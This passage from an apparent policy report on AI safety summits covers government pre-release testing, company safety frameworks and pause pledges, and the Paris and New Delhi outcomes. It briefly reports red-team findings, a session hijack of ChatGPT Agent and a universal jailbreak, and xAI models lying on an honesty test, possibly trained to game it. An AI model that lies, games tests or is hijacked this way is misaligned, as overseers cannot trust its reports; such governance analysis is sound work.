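The best-documented changes concern safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the model could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. OpenAI had given the British testers access to early, non-public versions of its safeguards, so they had a much better chance of finding faults than an ordinary customer.

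Anthropic gave a similar account that month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. Anthropic said it had then restructured the safeguards instead of patching the single weakness.

These are real changes in conduct, and the developers themselves attribute them to a government test. But both companies chose which examples to publish, and their private testers might have found the same faults later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which suggests that the published cases are not isolated. All the published cases are repairs, which cost a company much less than holding back a finished model. Neither company's account includes a launch cancelled because of what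 government testers found.

### Access in late 2026

The British institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, cannot force a company to share a model. In November 2024 officials still expected a law to support its work, but two years later Cavanaugh and Camilleri described it as relying on the developers' goodwill. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to work out technical standards with companies. In September 2026 the minister for AI told a parliamentary committee chair only that the government was still considering the full range of interventions (Narayan, 2026).

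In September 2026 it became clear that a developer's goodwill might not be enough to give the British institute access to new models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from the institute until US agencies had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A US official justified the request by saying that they were American companies. Anthropic had already limited its Mythos 5.1 model to organisations in the United States. Its launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September was the second time in a month that the British institute had gone without one of its models, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The same request covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out that day.

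The administration reversed itself after 17 days. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan, based on a report in the Telegraph. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American companies could again share unreleased models with Britain without defying their own government. Anthropic had shared models with the British institute since 2024, and decisions in Washington stopped and then restarted this arrangement. The institute's staff could not affect either decision, and the developers had little to do with them.

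The US government's testing agreements of 2024 were also voluntary, but it has other ways to put pressure on companies that operate under its laws. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, the government was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. A CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), adds that OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. So a government has changed how a frontier model was released, but it did this through political authority over a domestic company rather than the cooperative testing that participants discussed at Bletchley.

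The British institute may have more influence on ministers than on model launches. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, cited a letter from the institute when he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute's experts had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Three years after the summit, the institute had therefore given a head of government a technical assessment that did not come from a developer. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI compact in 2027, but it is too early to tell whether any rule will follow.

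### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also backed a shared review of the science, which the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair. Bengio explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the review was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Academics synthesise existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how people might reduce the risks. A panel of representatives from the participating countries advises them and comments on drafts, but the academics decide the final text. In the climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

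An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and its immediate purpose was to inform the Paris summit the next month. Ninety-six experts worked on it, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, and served the same purpose there.

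The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. That probably helps governments with very different views support it, but it also gives developers nothing specific to adopt or refuse. Its influence is therefore probably indirect. For example, California's expert working group cited the 2025 edition in its own report, and legislators then cited the working group in SB 53. No frontier developer seems to have named the safety report as its reason for setting a threshold or adding a safeguard. Company staff may still use it, without citing it, to learn what researchers agree on.

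### Whether testing would have come anyway

Much of the plan for testing existed before the summit. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic visited Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in Downing Street in May 2023 (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). In June Sunak announced that their three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to models for research and safety. It was unclear what they had agreed to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). In July seven companies also promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release.

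The British government already had a Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent months recruiting technical staff, and *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as a permanent version of that taskforce. Sunak had announced the institute a week before the summit. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that covered the testing of advanced models. Some government testing would almost certainly have gone ahead in both countries without the summit.

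It is hard to say whether government testing would have gone as far without the summit. Sunak announced the summit only days before he announced the companies' promise of early access, so that promise may have been part of the preparations, much as some IMF members removed restrictions before they signed. Hosting world leaders also gave Sunak a reason to turn a temporary taskforce into a lasting institution. That institution survived a change of government in 2024, and its American counterpart survived one in 2025 under a new name. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several would probably have done so later or not at all if Britain had only expanded its taskforce at home.

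The companies' change of course in 2024 is the hardest part to explain, because several possible causes came within a few months of each other. Politico embarrassed the companies in public, Britain and the United States agreed to work together, the British institute hired more experts, and 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments. British officials told Hersey that developers came forward because the institute was "world leading". Officials have an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible, because companies benefit from free testing by people who know more than they do about weapons or espionage. The Bletchley statement did not secure access on its own, since three large developers released models without British testing in the months after it.

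The scientific report probably depended on the summit more than the testing did. The countries at the summit gave the report its mandate, and nobody had already promised it to a prime minister or president. The United Nations did not agree to create its own scientific panel on AI until August 2025.

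## The Seoul summit of 2024 and the companies' safety frameworks

The companies did not sign anything at Bletchley that was specific enough to break, but they did six months later. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta signed, as did smaller developers such as Cohere, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi. China's government did not sign the summit's declaration, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts, but the Chinese startup Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments.

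Each of the sixteen companies promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company had to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

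The wording let signatories choose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments only "as appropriate", so a company could keep the pause pledge by setting its threshold where no model was likely to reach it. Signatories could also change their approach later if they published their reasons. The text named no one to check on them and set no penalty. But it required a public document by a certain date, which makes its influence easier to trace than that of anything agreed at Bletchley.

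### Who published a framework, and when

Four more companies signed just before the deadline. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the list on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. The table marks these late signatories with an asterisk.

| Signatory | First published framework | Timing |
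|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Before Seoul |
| Google | May 2024 | Days before Seoul |
| Naver | 2024 | Between Seoul and the deadline |
| Magic* | 2024 | Before it signed |
| Meta | February 2025 | Month of the deadline |
| G42 | February 2025 | Month of the deadline |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Month of the deadline |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Month of the deadline |
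| Amazon | February 2025 | Month of the deadline |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 | Full version six months late |
| Nvidia* | By May 2025 | Within about three months of the deadline |
| IBM | None for severe risks | Summarised its existing practices |
| Samsung | None for severe risks | Published a framework for AI on its devices |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | Never |
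| MiniMax*, 01.AI* | None | Never |

There were twelve published frameworks in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), and METR counted twelve again in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a June 2026 conference, found that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies. No signatory had withdrawn its framework, so the count in mid-2026 was still twelve.

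### What the dates show

The summit did not produce the first frameworks. Anthropic published its own eight months before Seoul, and OpenAI five months before. Google DeepMind published its framework only days beforehand, and the approaching summit may have sped up its release, but the company had told the British government in October 2023 that it was preparing one. METR noted in August 2024 that these three were the only signatories with detailed policies before they signed. Like Alder, the imaginary company, they promised to do what they had already arranged.

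The evidence that the summit influenced companies is much better for those that followed. Only two, Naver and Magic, published frameworks in the eight months after Seoul. Then five published in the month of the deadline, xAI put out a draft, and Nvidia followed by May. Publication then stopped. If these companies had been adopting frameworks for their own reasons, publication would probably have been spread over 2024 and 2025. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also found that companies had announced over half of the twelve frameworks in 2025.

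Many companies published their frameworks in the same month, most likely because they had promised governments a document by the Paris summit and did not want to arrive without it. No law explains the timing, since the European Union's rules for general-purpose models did not begin to apply until August 2025 and California's law took effect the following January. Companies may also have hoped that voluntary frameworks would soften the legislation they could see coming, but that motive would not have led so many of them to publish at the same time.

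There is also some direct evidence. METR (2025) described the documents from IBM and Samsung as responses to the Seoul commitments, though it did not count them as full frameworks. Google has publicly described the commitments as an obligation it is fulfilling. xAI had needed a summit to produce its first draft, but by the end of 2025 it had a legal reason to keep its framework current. In its revision of 30 December, xAI (2025) wrote that the new text complied with California's law, which took effect two days later.

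California's law would eventually have required large American developers to publish a framework, so Seoul may have brought publication forward by about a year for companies such as Meta and Amazon. Its effect on Cohere, Naver and G42 could be larger, because they had less reason to expect an American state to require a framework from them. Legislators might also have hesitated to require frameworks if only three companies had written one.

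The frameworks were mostly Anthropic's idea. Williams and Freund point out that many companies modelled theirs on its policy. The summit added a deadline and an audience of governments, which seem to have led companies to follow Anthropic's example after seeing it for a year or more without doing so.

This pressure has limits. By METR's count, six signatories had produced no framework, and they faced no formal consequence. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but has no framework in the Seoul sense, and neither do DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers that never signed.

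Zhang and colleagues describe how seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Chinese rules already require developers of public chatbots to register them and pass a security assessment, although these checks mainly cover content rather than catastrophic risks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. A company without a safety framework may therefore still test its models, but outsiders cannot find out in advance what result would make it stop.

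Magic also complicates the comparison. It wrote a framework before it signed the commitments, so it probably signed because it was already willing to do what they required. Von Stein found the same selection problem among members of the IMF. With so few companies, the clustering of dates is better evidence of influence than any comparison between signatories and non-signatories.

### What the frameworks contain

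Most frameworks apply the if-then principle to a short list of dangerous abilities. METR found that the most common are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner.

OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's thresholds from the same period made a similar distinction between helping people with basic technical training and helping a state weapons programme.

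Whether a model crosses a risk threshold depends heavily on what the company compares it with. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets from its model against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that does not change as technology improves. Meta's original thresholds applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own did not meet the threshold. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore follow their own frameworks and reach opposite conclusions.

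The later frameworks are uneven. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, and the three without them, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, all came after Seoul. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but contains little about the catastrophic risks that the other frameworks address. Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks, however, have thresholds much like those of the leaders.

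When Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. It is more telling that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic's competitors had therefore already committed to useful things that Anthropic had not, and vice versa.

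Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" attached to major steps like pausing development, often with no indication of who would decide. A company can honour a promise to consider a pause by discussing it briefly, even if it then carries on with development.

### From publishing to practice

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, released grades for the original sixteen signatories. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta, which had published its framework. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades are the opinion of an advocacy group, but anyone can verify its finding that several companies had missed the deadline altogether.

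xAI, Elon Musk's company, met it in form only. As Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported, its eight-page draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". The draft also failed to explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, which was a central part of what the company had signed. xAI promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May 2025, and missed that date without comment. In July it released Grok 4 with no safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The fuller framework that xAI (2025) eventually published is dated 20 August.

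That version set a rare numerical limit. xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports xAI's defence that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a coding model may be more dangerous because it acts on its own for longer. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. It is hard to know whether xAI had made the model more honest or had only trained it to do better on the test.

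### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public argument about compliance involved Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its term for a system card. It said the model led rivals by "meaningful margins", and within days made it available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the missing card appeared to break Google's promises in Seoul and an earlier one to the White House.

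Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said the release was "experimental". She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model was ready for full launch. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page account of its tests, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The account mentioned outside testers without naming them.

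Four months later, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter and made its own case in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety results on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model.

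Google denied any breach. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a spokesperson told TIME. Google said the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, but confirmed that it had given the institute access only after the release.

Google arguably kept to the wording of the Seoul commitments. They require companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. They also require companies to report publicly on what their models can do and to explain how outsiders are involved, but they set no deadline for either. Google's defence that the release was experimental is much weaker. Calling a dangerous model experimental does not reduce the harm that hundreds of millions of users could do with it, and a safety report is most useful before they have access.

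Other companies' safety reports had also been late, brief or missing. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool also came 22 days after launch. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", and that Meta released only a brief document with Llama 4. PauseAI said it had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

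The commitments did give the parliamentarians a text to quote and Google a reason to answer. Google then disclosed who had tested the model and when, information it had earlier declined to give journalists. This small gain in openness took five months and a campaign.

### When a model reaches a threshold

By 2026 the disputes had moved from late reports to the frameworks' central rules. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. The outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the wording clear.

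Google also faced a dispute that month, over its promise to run new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its existing evaluations covered it. It then said that it had run additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated mode had been running on an entirely new model.

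In each case the company interpreted its own rule, and no independent body could settle the question before release. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. Most other signatories still assess their own compliance with no outside review.

Frameworks can still change what a company does. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these protections in May 2025 and has kept them in place since. This is the company's own account, but the protections are costly and affect real users, so they are hard to dismiss as empty promises. However, Anthropic committed to them in 2023, before the Seoul summit could have influenced it.

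### The retreat from the pause pledge

The pause pledge was the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments and has lasted the least well. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0 (February 2026).

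The pledge had begun to weaken much earlier. Williams and Freund traced the exception for competitors through each version of the policy. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover a far more ordinary situation, in which any developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

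Anthropic still promises to delay, but in fewer circumstances than before. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it will delay development and deployment if it is about to have a model that can match large teams of top researchers and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay lasts until Anthropic has made a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise, which applies when a delay would harm the company least, therefore lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

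Anthropic's main reason for removing the pledge is that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others continued, it argues, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor reported, that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it removed the pledge.

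Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, gave a less flattering reason. Because crossing a threshold could force a ruinous pause, the old policy created what he called "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But any pause pledge that a company enforces on itself has this weakness, because the people who judge the test results also face the consequences of an unwelcome one. The tests had also become harder to interpret. Anthropic could no longer show that its models posed little biological risk, but it could not show that the risk was high either.

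Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a report on the overall risk of its models, published every three to six months, and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Williams and Freund were at first dismayed by the change but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company admit what it will not do than leave in place a promise it would break, and they value the reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they object that a company which blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's promises were worth anything.

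At least one other leading developer had openly made its safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic did. Google DeepMind updated its framework in the week before the Paris deadline, writing that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta had originally promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

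The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that all four companies have since "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its key findings group these changes together, although they differ in kind. Deleting a pledge, as Anthropic did, is easier to notice than adding a condition that might excuse the company from keeping it. The practical difference may be small if several companies are racing, because the condition will then nearly always be met.

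The Seoul pledge makes no exception for what competitors do. On a plain reading, a signatory that reserves the right to continue past its own threshold because a rival has done so is no longer keeping the pledge. A company could answer that the pledge also allows signatories to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did explain at length. But that clause seems intended to let companies improve their methods as the science develops, and it would be odd if it also let them drop the promise those methods were meant to serve.

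The Index records that by mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. This time, each made its support conditional on other leading developers, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. These conditions fit the argument of Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need enforcement. They also mean the companies now think only a binding agreement could sustain the promise they made separately in Seoul.

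### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published its Index since 2024, and the July 2026 edition is the broadest recent attempt to compare developers' practices. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded each company in six areas. The published grades are averages of the experts' grades.

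The table shows each company's grades for safety frameworks, one of the six areas, in the July 2025, December 2025 and latest editions, followed by its overall grade.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Frameworks, July 2025 | Frameworks, December 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | D+ | C+ | C | C |
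| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | F | D- | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | No | Not graded | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | Not graded | F | F |

Among companies that never wrote a framework, signing in Seoul made no visible difference. Mistral, which signed, came last overall, behind both companies that had not. Z.ai and Alibaba scored almost the same. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' low but passing marks largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative.

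The reviewers sharply criticized the changes to the pause pledges, calling them a "moving goalpost" that had undermined all the companies' safety frameworks. Yet between December and July, the period in which Anthropic dropped its pledge, the grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-. The panel may have given Anthropic credit for the new risk reports or for the detail in the rest of the policy. Anyone following only the grades would have concluded that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

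Expert grading has other weaknesses. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a wide split. Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not and may have lost marks for practices they never described. The latest edition also added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, so a company's overall grade can change even if its conduct does not.

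Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, who took part in the Ditchley dialogue. A panel with different views might have graded more generously. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because the customers who run such models choose many of the safeguards themselves. The objection is fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why a company that promised a safety framework in 2024 still had none two years later.

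Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an obvious interest in saying so, although more companies take part now than at the start. The graders agree more on how the companies rank than on what scores they deserve. The Midas Project, Stelling and colleagues, and the Index all rank Anthropic first, but Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 34%, while the other two gave a B-.

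## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the loss of follow-up

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul were due at the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France changed the name from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" and brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the summit's size made consensus harder but suited France's aim of attracting investment. The French government announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

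The programme grew too, with separate tracks on topics such as the future of work. A month before the summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that this breadth could shift attention from the few developers of the most advanced systems to a much larger group of technology companies. They wrote the memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, after a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. Its thirty authors included Yoshua Bengio and two Google DeepMind employees.

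### The consultation before Paris

In autumn 2024 five organisations ran a public consultation for the Paris summit: the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the French Digital Council and the online consultation platform Make.org. Anyone could answer its question, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), which is also the title of the results page. By the time it closed on 4 November, 11,661 people had taken part, casting 121,325 votes on 649 proposals, or about ten per person. Voters could agree or disagree with a proposal and attach a label such as "Realistic" or "Nonsense!". Make.org's algorithm used the votes and labels to find the most popular ideas, which fell into six themes. The first listed was monitoring the expansion of AI.

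The organisers published their *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024) on 21 November and promised to pass the results to the summit's working groups. More than 200 experts from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific bodies also gave their views, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The organisers considered this the most extensive consultation before any global AI summit.

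The members of the public who took part were self-selected, whereas organisers of a mini-public usually pick members by lot. They also voted on short proposals instead of working through the arguments together. The results show which ideas appealed to people who were already interested, but not what a cross-section of the public would recommend after studying the subject.

Some of the final text resembles what they wanted. In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and another observatory for its energy use. These observatories would do some monitoring, but they had no role in checking whether companies kept their promises. As with the Brussels mobility panel, the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The working groups already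 existed when they received the results, and jobs were already on France's agenda. The organisers had also asked only about serving the public good, which was close to the French government's intended theme for the summit.

### The Paris statement and the Seoul deadline

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the statement, but the United States, where most frontier developers are based, and Britain, which had started the summit series, refused. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned the summit that too much regulation could destroy a young industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

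The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and briefly noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but they did not record which companies had published a framework. No government or summit body appears to have officially reviewed the companies' compliance, though nonprofits such as The Midas Project tracked it. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the series has no system for tracking progress from one summit to the next.

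The deadline had led several companies to publish even without an official check, but it could work only once. The statement set no new date for companies that had missed it, and they had little reason to expect the next host to ask.

### The New Delhi commitments

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in a developing country. The Asia Group, a consultancy, puts attendance at more than 500,000 in its briefing *The Big Picture* (2026). Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* introduces a collection of essays that follows the change in language from existential risk at Bletchley in 2023 to "secure and trusted AI" in 2026.

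Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted the declaration, and later counts are slightly higher. The United States and China both endorsed it. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* contrasts the US endorsement with its refusal in Paris. The US still opposed international rules, and its delegate said in New Delhi that it would "totally reject" global governance of AI. The declaration was easier to sign because its measures were voluntary. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security.

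The companies made their own promises on 19 February. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as did the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. There were two:

- **Data on use.** Companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
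- **Multilingual evaluation.** Companies will improve how they test their systems in different languages and cultural settings, especially those of developing countries.

Neither promise covers catastrophic risk or when a company should hold back a model. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, companies can also choose their own methods and tools for the language tests. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise and publish results that can't be compared.

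The usage data is not due until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Some companies were already doing what they promised. Anthropic had been publishing its Economic Index, which draws on anonymised conversations with Claude, since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September. Another edition of either would fulfil the commitment but, like Alder's six weeks of testing, would be poor evidence of the summit's influence. A signatory's first usage report would be stronger evidence. On languages, The Asia Group lists an Anthropic project with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI to develop locally relevant evaluations. Anthropic announced it around the time of the summit, so the work probably began before the company signed.

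The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a G7 scheme in which developers describe their own practices. The framework may be losing political support. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts they issued that summer. Participants in the summer's AI meetings generally agreed that they needed more data on how people use AI, but acknowledged that it would be hard to collect.

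### The case for India's agenda

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, presented the commitments as the start of an approach led by developing countries. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he argued that usage data will let governments base decisions about jobs and skills on evidence, and that language testing will help AI work in every country. He said the aim was to balance "innovation with equity and real-world impact".

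Outside supporters made a similar case. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language commitment the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it. Jhalak Kakkar co-wrote both this paper and the critique with Hickok, so a person can welcome the promise and still doubt that the summits will make companies keep it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and campaign groups, welcomed the emphasis on usage data because its researchers had recommended it.

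Safety is also a reason to test in more languages. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili, and a chatbot that gives sound medical advice in one language may give bad advice in another. For a health ministry in a poor country, such failures may be more pressing than the thresholds in a company's safety framework.

Two long-time campaigners on AI risk reacted differently. Stuart Russell told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever "in the corridors", but that these subjects had not reached the official outcome. He was partly wrong about child safety, which has its own document among the twelve on IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* page, though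 the companies' two commitments do not cover it.

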